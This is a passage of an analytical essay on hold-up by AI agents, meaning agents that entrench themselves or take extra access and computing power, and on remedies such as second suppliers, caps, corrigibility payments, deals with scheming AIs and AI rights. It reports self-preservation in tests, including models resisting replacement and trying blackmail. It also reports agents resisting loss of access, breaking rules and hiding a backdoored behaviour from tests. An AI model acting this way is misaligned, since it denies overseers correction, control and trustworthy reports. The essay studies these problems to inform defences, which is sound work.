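Anthropic chose to delegate this work and gained the extra output. Claude gained discretion and the use of computing power, but the 26 per cent figure measures who led the work, not what Claude requested. Unlike the insurer that built its claims department around one agent, Anthropic regularly replaces one Claude model with another, so it depends more on having some capable model than on keeping any particular one. For hold-up to occur, an unwanted aim would have to persist from one model to the next. This might happen more easily if the current model leads some of the work on its successor.

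### The return of GPT-4o

Customers' attachment to a model can also protect it from replacement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that so many paying customers protested that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers, and that GPT-4o was known for a "people-pleasing communication style".

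OpenAI (2026) later said it reversed its decision because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models now had better personalities and more support for creative work, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts all ChatGPT users, it understates demand, because most of them did not pay and so could not choose GPT-4o.

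OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, although its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said that developers could still use the model through the company's programming interface. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had already started building their own versions.

OpenAI made both decisions. Its subscribers kept a model they liked, OpenAI presumably kept some subscriptions it would otherwise have lost, and GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. In explaining the decisions, OpenAI mentioned requests from customers but none from the model.

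Reliance clearly mattered, since customers who could have switched without loss would have had little reason to protest. But this doesn't make it hold-up. The subscribers were paying for something they wanted, and OpenAI bore the cost of running an extra model to please them. GPT-4o didn't use its position to make anyone accept a loss they would otherwise have refused. If training for approval produced the style that people grew attached to, it also made the model harder to retire, whether or not the model had any such aim. That protection ended once OpenAI thought its newer models were good enough substitutes.

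### What Anthropic does for retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of every model it had released to the public, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that it uses extensively inside the company. Anthropic said it would also interview each model before retirement and record its preferences about future models, but did not promise to act on those preferences.

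Anthropic gave several reasons. Some users value particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and models might have experiences that matter morally, which it called the most speculative reason. It also cited safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Claude Opus 4 preferred to argue for its continued existence by ethical means, but misbehaved when the test ruled those out.

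The safety reason looks like a concession to an anticipated reaction, because Anthropic was giving models something partly to influence how they would behave. But the models' leverage didn't come from any investment Anthropic had made in keeping them, and the company was retiring them anyway. Their position was closer to that of the agents that tried blackmail. Anthropic also described preserving the weights as a small, inexpensive step, so it gave up little surplus.

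Anthropic tried out the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers were broadly neutral about its retirement. The answers included requests for Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had come to value particular models. The company wrote a standard procedure and published a page of advice for those users. Neither request would have given Sonnet 3.6 more resources, access or autonomy.

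Claude Opus 3 received more. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers. The model made a request only after Anthropic asked about its preferences, when it expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works". According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company then suggested a blog, and the model agreed. Anthropic planned to review each essay and publish one a week for at least three months.

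Anthropic said it chose to keep Opus 3 available because many users and researchers found its character especially appealing. Keeping models available takes computing power, and the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models. The company made no promise to do the same for others. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from an automation company to its customers, warned that requests to Opus 4 would fail from that date. Opus 4 had argued for its continued existence in tests, whereas Opus 3 had told its interviewers that it was "at peace" with retirement. Two models can't establish a rule, but the comparison fits a company responding to its customers better than one giving in to a model's resistance.

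Developers may face fewer demands from future models. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay by Fiora Starlight (2026) for the research group Anima Labs, presents evidence that older Claude models strongly dislike the prospect of retirement and that newer ones dislike it much less. Starlight suspects the newer models have adapted harmfully to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic considers it part of the solution to train models to view retirement more positively. A developer that can train away a model's objections has less need to make concessions, provided the training changes the model's behavior as well as its answers in interviews.

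### Separating reliance from earned trust

None of Anthropic's studies varied the cost of replacing an agent while keeping its reliability the same. Its experiment with paid testers comes closest to testing the human side of the question, because it controlled what people saw and recorded what they approved, but the testers had invested nothing in the agent. Zhang and colleagues varied how well a principal could manage without an agent, but they measured the agent's resistance, not how much a person would give the agent.

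A better study would adapt the switching-cost test to measure what principals grant rather than what agents take. Suppose a large firm gives 400 managers the same agent for six months, with no updates, and shows them all the same record of its mistakes. It randomly assigns them to two groups. For one group, the firm has already connected and tested a second agent of equal quality, so a manager could switch in an afternoon. For the other, switching would take two months.

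After three months, the agent asks every manager for access to the team's whole mailboxes, although its work needs only their calendars. Suppose 30 per cent of the managers who can switch easily agree. The explanations then predict different results for the others. (All these figures are invented.)

| What drives the decision | Agree when switching is easy | Agree when switching is hard |
|---|---|---|
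| Earned trust alone | 30% | 30% |
| Reliance as well | 30% | 45% |
| Caution about depending on one agent | 30% | 20% |

The last row is a real possibility because a manager with no fallback has more to lose if the agent does damage. With 200 managers in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of 15 points. But reliance might have a smaller effect, and a study would need about 1,400 managers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 points.

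The request has to be for something the work doesn't need, because a manager who expects to keep an agent for longer has a good reason to spend time setting up useful permissions, and this could look like giving in to the agent. The firm could also tell half of each group, truthfully, that the agent will never learn whether they agreed. If the gap between the groups disappears for those managers, the others were probably afraid of how the agent would react to a refusal.

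Reliance might also lead people to give an agent more by raising their trust in it. People who can't easily switch may persuade themselves that the agent is better than it is. The researchers should therefore ask every manager to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. If managers who can't easily switch give lower estimates than the others after seeing the same record, the two groups differ in trust even though the study held the agent's actual reliability constant.

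Scheduled retirements offer an easier but rougher test. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. These customers have to prepare for a new model anyway, so moving to a rival vendor adds less work than usual. If reliance had been leading them to let the old model do more, they should now become stricter with it, compared with customers whose models are staying. But they might also become stricter because they have less reason to set up permissions for a model that is about to be retired, or because Anthropic warns that such models are likely to be less reliable.

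## Which remedies for hold-up still work?

When economists devised the usual remedies for hold-up, they assumed that whoever takes the surplus is a person or firm that can own property, sign a contract and lose future business. An AI agent can't own property or sign a contract, and it may not care about future business. Some remedies still work because they depend only on what the principal does. Others work only if the agent wants something that the principal can withhold.

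### Ownership

Common ownership is the theory's main remedy, and it still protects a company from the vendor. A company that runs its own copy of an agent doesn't have to worry about the vendor raising the fee or withdrawing the model. If the agent itself takes the surplus, ownership gives the company the right to retrain or replace it, but doesn't by itself make either cheaper.

The insurer's claims agent yields $100,000 a month and can take up to $18,000 of that before switching becomes worthwhile. Owning the agent outright would not change this threshold, because a new agent would still know less about the insurer's files and switching would still cost $240,000.

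Ownership helps if the insurer can retrain the agent, and its value depends on how reliably retraining changes the agent's aims. Suppose retraining costs 96 and always stops the agent from taking surplus. Over 24 months, it pays for itself if the agent would otherwise take more than 4 a month. If retraining works only half the time, that threshold rises to 8 a month.

### Contracts and damages

A long-term contract protects a publisher because a court can order the press owner to pay damages. Even between firms, litigation can be slow. Klein and colleagues cite Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium in the 1970s. Nearly three years later, the courts had not decided the lawsuits, and customers who settled had accepted much less than their contracts promised.

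A court can't collect damages from an AI agent, but the insurer can sue the vendor. If the contract makes the vendor pay for the agent's unauthorised access or unnecessary computing, the vendor has a reason to look for this behaviour and train it away. Damages therefore still work indirectly if the insurer can prove its loss and the vendor can control the agent. It is easier to prove that an agent exceeded its budget than that it read claims less closely than it could have.

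Software can enforce some promises without a court. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes machine-enforced commitments for AI agents. For example, a program could compare an agent's payment instructions with the payment service's statements and, if they don't match, issue a refund from funds reserved in advance. This works only if a program can check whether the promise was broken, so it suits a spending limit better than a promise to be careful. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), AI agents playing a trading game make contracts with each other because they otherwise hesitate to rely on future cooperation. Some of these contracts are in a format that a program can evaluate, and others are in ordinary language.

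Binding promises worked well in the hold-up game between AI agents, where every seller invested when the buyer's option was binding. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", because it also makes extortion easier. An agent that could bind itself to stay within its budget could also bind itself to do worse work whenever its principal cut that budget. The principal would then gain nothing by testing the threat, because the agent would be bound to carry it out.

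### Reputation payments and bonds

Klein and colleagues thought that firms rely less on courts than on the threat of losing future business. A customer pays a supplier a premium above the supplier's running costs, and stops if the supplier cheats. This deters cheating only if the present value of the future premiums exceeds what the supplier could gain by cheating once. The premium therefore has to be larger if cheating is hard to detect or the relationship will be short.

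A forfeitable bond also deters hold-up. The peach pickers who demanded $390,000 instead of the usual $45,000 stood to gain $345,000, so a bond of that size would have removed the temptation. At 10 per cent interest, such a bond earns $34,500 a year. The farmer could get similar protection by paying the union that much extra each year for as long as it kept its word, but this would take more than two-thirds of the farmer's normal $50,000 return.

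Premiums fail if both sides know when the relationship will end. A supplier with no future premium to lose will cheat in the last period. The customer expects this and won't trust the supplier in the period before, and so on back to the start. Klein and colleagues suggest bringing in a third party, such as an escrow agent, or relying on a brand name that the supplier could otherwise sell.

An AI vendor has a brand to protect, but an agent would need to post something it values as a bond. A company might give its agent a reserve of computing time for its own experiments, and cancel the reserve if an audit finds that the agent has taken surplus without authorisation. This would work only if the agent wants the reserve and expects to be around to use it, so announcing a retirement date would weaken the threat. An agent that cares only about today's task would ignore the threat, but it also has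 no reason to entrench itself. An agent that takes surplus out of a habit picked up in training is harder to deter, because a penalty may not change the habit unless it is also part of the training.

Klein and colleagues describe another kind of bond, used by the ice-cream chain Tastee-Freeze. Franchisees had to buy all their equipment from the chain except one patented part, which it rented to them for a dollar a month. Klein and colleagues believe this was meant to make the equipment worth much less to a franchisee who lost the franchise for letting quality slip. Similarly, a company could hold the key that decrypts its agent's notes. If the company suspended the agent, the agent would lose the notes, but a successor could still read them. But whoever holds a bond can abuse it, as when a franchisor ends a franchise without good cause. An agent that expected to lose its bond anyway would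 have no reason to behave.

### A second supplier and portable records

A tested second agent and portable records lower the replacement threshold whatever the incumbent wants. In the insurer's case, they cut the switching cost from 240 to 48 and the threshold from 18 to 10. A second agent that also handles some claims from the start learns the insurer's files. If that narrowed the gap in monthly yield from 8 to 3, the threshold would fall to 3 + 2 = 5.

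Suppose it costs 4 a month to keep the second agent ready. If the incumbent would otherwise take the full 18, the insurer saves 13 and comes out 9 ahead. But if the incumbent would never have taken more than 5, the insurer spends 4 a month for nothing.

A second agent gives no protection if it runs on the same model and takes just as much. With the original switching cost, the insurer keeps 100 − *t* by staying and 82 − *t* by leaving, so there is no longer a threshold of *t* above which leaving is better. Two vendors may build on the same model under different names, so a buyer needs to know which model each one uses. Different models might also have similar unwanted aims if their developers trained them similarly. The company also shouldn't let the incumbent choose or test its possible successor, since many models gave biased advice about their own replacement.

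Portability has limits even when the second agent is different. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that open standards make a software firm's interface portable but may not make its economic position portable. A tax specialist can connect its product to another general-purpose agent, but it can't bring the customers who reach it through the first. Hydari and Muzaffar advise such firms to avoid depending on a single provider and to keep approvals and evidence trails under their own control. This would also help a company that distrusts the agent itself, because a replacement agent can follow rules the company keeps in one place more easily than rules scattered across prompts.

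### Limits on budgets and permissions

Shleifer and Vishny expect firms that can't judge every project to use simple rules. Head offices often give each division a fixed capital budget, or approve only projects that promise a return well above the firm's cost of capital. Such limits block some projects that would make a manager harder to replace, and they reduce lobbying by division managers. They also slow spending, so the head office can see how a manager performs before granting more money. However, they also lead the firm to shelve some good projects.

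For an AI agent, the equivalent remedies are caps on computing and storage, permissions that expire unless someone renews them, and a ban on keeping records in a format that only one agent handles well. These work regardless of the agent's goals if the company's own systems enforce them.

A company can also require a higher return from projects that would make the agent harder to replace. For example, converting the claims files to the agent's preferred format cost the insurer 30 and let the agent take up to another 120 over two years. A cautious insurer would therefore approve the conversion only if it expected a return of more than 150, rather than 30. If the agent would never have used its leverage, this rule would block some worthwhile conversions.

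Tight limits can backfire, since the agents tested by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues broke rules far more often when they could not finish the job by following the official procedure. A cap should therefore leave the agent enough resources for the job and a quick way to ask for more. Starting with a low limit is also probably easier than reducing a high one, because the agents tested by Zhang and colleagues resisted most often when they had to give up access or computing power. Caps do little to control how an agent uses its discretion, since it can stay within its budget and still do careless work.

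### Paying an agent to accept change

Shleifer and Vishny suggest that a board can make a manager less eager to entrench himself by promising him generous severance pay. AI researchers have considered putting similar compensation into a system's reward function. Stuart Armstrong worked on this idea, as did Nate Soares and colleagues in a 2015 paper on "corrigibility", meaning a system's willingness to accept correction.

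Suppose an agent expects to score 100 points under its present reward function and 40 under the one its developers want to substitute. It would give up as many as 60 points to prevent the change. The developers therefore add a rule that credits it with

*C* = (expected score without the change) − (expected score after the change),

which here is 60 points. The agent now expects 100 either way and gains nothing by resisting. The credit is only a number in the reward function, so it costs the developers no real resources.

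The credit has to be accurate, because an agent that expects too little will resist the change and one that expects too much will try to provoke it. An indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken off switch. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield report that neither Armstrong nor Soares and colleagues were optimistic about building powerful systems that would neither resist nor manipulate such changes. The method also doesn't apply directly to current language models, because training shapes their behaviour in advance and they don't keep a running score to which a developer could add the credit.

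This compensation is the "buy-out" that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had in mind, and they warn that its size depends on the first reward function. If that function gives points for stored data, the agent might fill more storage and raise its expected score from 100 to 150, which raises the compensation from 60 to 110. If the function covers only today's task, the agent expects little from tomorrow and needs little compensation. When the agent wants real computing power or access instead of points, the developers have to give up something of value, and the buy-out becomes a form of hold-up.

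Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore advise designers to plan for the buy-out when they choose the first reward function. They also suggest building agents that are uncertain about what their designers want, because such an agent may value correction as information.

### Making deals with AI systems

A developer could also openly offer a system something it wants in exchange for cooperation. *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes this for systems that secretly pursue their own aims but are too weak to have much chance of seizing power. The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. In return, the system might reveal its real aims, stop sabotaging research or point out security flaws.

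AI systems aren't legal persons, so the trustees would make the contract on the system's behalf. The system could direct some of the money to harmless purposes once the developer had partly confirmed that it was cooperating. The foundation would invest most of the rest until better tools could show whether the system had kept its word.

Redwood Research is concerned with preventing an AI takeover, but a deal could also get an agent to stop secretly taking resources. Suppose the insurer's agent takes access and computing power that cost the insurer 12 a month, when computing power costing 3 would serve its aims equally well. Both sides would gain if the agent gave up everything it was taking in exchange for an openly agreed allowance of computing power that cost the insurer more than 3 but less than 12. But the agent could accept the allowance and keep taking, so the insurer would still need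 audits.

Lukas Finnveden, in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, thinks most of the benefit of such deals would come from information, especially about whether a system has aims that its developer didn't intend. For instance, a developer might let a system spend $1 billion, subject to safety checks, in return for convincing evidence that it is misaligned.

Finnveden also discusses promising to pay any system enough that it won't regret helping. He warns that this would favour a ruthless system over a decent one, because the ruthless system gives up more by cooperating. In a hold-up case, the promise would reward entrenchment, since an agent able to take 18 a month would receive more than one able to take 5. A fixed price for a specified result avoids this.

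### Contract and property rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, much as corporations can. At present, someone who promises a system computing power in return for a new vaccine can break the promise without penalty. Even if the person keeps the promise, the system's owner can confiscate the computing power.

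A simple sale illustrates the value of contracts. The buyer and seller get 3 each if both keep their word and 1 each if neither does. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so without enforcement both cheat. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation and legal costs, the cheat's payoff falls from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 from honest trade, so both keep their word.

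Salib and Goldstein then let either side end the game with an attack, which is worth 5,000 if the other side is unprepared. Each trade is worth 3, so 1,667 trades are worth more than an attack. They say that if future gains counted for less than present ones, the two sides would generally need more trades. This holds only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent a trade. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. A discount below 0.06 per cent is plausible for trades that happen many times a day, but not for a series of new vaccines.

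If an AI agent had legal rights, it would have property to lose, so contracts and bonds could be used against the agent itself. Salib and Goldstein argue that further penalties barely deter a system that already expects its owner to switch it off. A system with an income could face penalties in proportion to its offences.

But rights wouldn't prevent hold-up. The peach pickers presumably had all of these rights and could still demand $390,000. Rights would also weaken some remedies while strengthening others. An agent that could sue its owner for deleting it, or perhaps for retraining it against its will, would be harder to replace.

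### Objections to deals and rights

An agent may not believe a promise. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, from the research organisation Forethought, notes that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests and that developers largely control what the systems see. Finnveden imagines a sincere offer of half of all future resources. If there is a 50 per cent chance that people would keep the promise, and the system halves the value again because it can't trust the evidence, the offer is worth only 12.5 per cent of all future resources to it.

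Developers can respond by publishing a policy on when they will be honest with their models, and then keeping to it. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that moral reasons for keeping promises to AI systems could make such a policy more credible. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon. That would suit the insurer, whose agent could quickly find out whether the extra computing time had arrived. Prioritizing such deals doesn't help much with promises about the distant future, which a company may not survive to keep.

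Payments also add to an agent's resources. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems with property could buy computing power, political influence or weapons. They argue that weak systems could do little harm with the money, and that the most powerful would be just as dangerous without rights. For systems in between, they expect conflict if people refuse to grant rights, so granting them would at worst delay that conflict. They would also ban systems from improving their own capabilities without human oversight.

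Their reply assumes that conflict is otherwise almost certain, which isn't plausible for an ordinary claims agent. An insurer that gave its agent more storage or access might just make it harder to replace. Computing time on idle processors, with no permanent storage, would be safer.

The payment might also have to be very large. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers a system that values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has an even chance of seizing everything. Such a system would rebel unless people offered it more than half of everything. A risk-averse system would settle for less. If its satisfaction rose with the square root of its resources, a guaranteed 25 per cent would be worth as much to it as an even chance of everything.

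Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argued in 2026 that protecting models' welfare makes them hard to control. He worries that models will learn in training that their welfare matters. Deals could have a similar effect by teaching models to bargain. Redwood Research itself expects that models trained on news about deals might ask for a deal even when they can't deliver what they promise.

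But making a deal with a model doesn't require telling it that it has welfare. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says that AI systems only have to "act like they're able to make deals". Salib and Goldstein also base their argument on how systems behave, not on whether they are conscious. Developers could discourage empty requests by paying only systems that prove useful. Bargaining itself might still teach models to seek more. Researchers could test this by training one of two identical models on documents about deals and comparing what each then asks for or takes.

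### Training the agent not to want the gains

A developer that could reliably train an agent not to want extra access, resources or autonomy wouldn't need to pay or threaten it. Some models already resist much less than others, but the tests by Zhang and colleagues don't show whether training against resistance caused the difference.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest adapting a remedy from economics, "selling the firm to the agent". A person who buys a business for a fixed sum and keeps all the profit has a strong incentive to run it well. The AI equivalent is to reward a system for the owner's wider results. For example, a system that tags photographs on a social network might also lose points for bad publicity. The insurer's agent might lose points for anything that raised the future cost of replacing it, so that it would no longer benefit from entrenching itself.

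Such a reward has to cover losses that are hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economists' work on jobs with several tasks, where rewarding the task that is easy to measure can lead workers to do the others less well. For example, a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need. Similarly, penalties for excess computing might lead an agent to use less of it by doing careless work.

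Training may also hide a behaviour without removing it. Finnveden cites an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately gave models a harmful behaviour triggered by a particular cue. At first, researchers' test prompts also triggered it up to 15 per cent of the time. Further training taught the models not to show the behaviour in response to those prompts, but it remained just as common when the real cue appeared. Ordinary training may never produce such a behaviour, but the experiment shows that a model can learn to pass a test for a behaviour and still have it.

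Customers who only rent access have to rely on the developer's tests. Even the developer may struggle to test an agent that plans ahead, because the agent might withhold information to protect its current goals.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it requires | Does it survive when the agent is the taker? |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Affordable retraining or replacement | Partly; the owner keeps the right to act, but acting is no cheaper |
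| Contracts and damages | Someone to sue and a loss that the principal can prove | Only through the vendor, unless agents gain legal rights |
| Promises enforced by software | A breach that a program can detect, and resources set aside | Yes, for narrow promises such as spending limits |
| Reputation payments and bonds | Something the agent values and expects to keep, plus audits | Partly; they restrain vendors, but only some agents |
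| Second supplier and portable records | A different model and records that it can use | Yes, unless both agents have the same unwanted aims |
| Caps on budgets and permissions | Enforcement that the agent can't override | Yes for resources and access, but not for careless work |
| Compensation for being changed | An explicit reward function and an accurate estimate | Not yet; it doesn't apply directly to current language models |
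| Deals with AI systems | An offer that the agent wants and believes, plus audits | Possibly, for small payments that the agent can soon check |
| Contract and property rights | New laws | Uncertain; they would help contracts and bonds but could make replacement harder |
| Training away the unwanted aims | Reliable training and a way to confirm that it worked | Yes if it succeeds, but developers can't yet be sure that it has |
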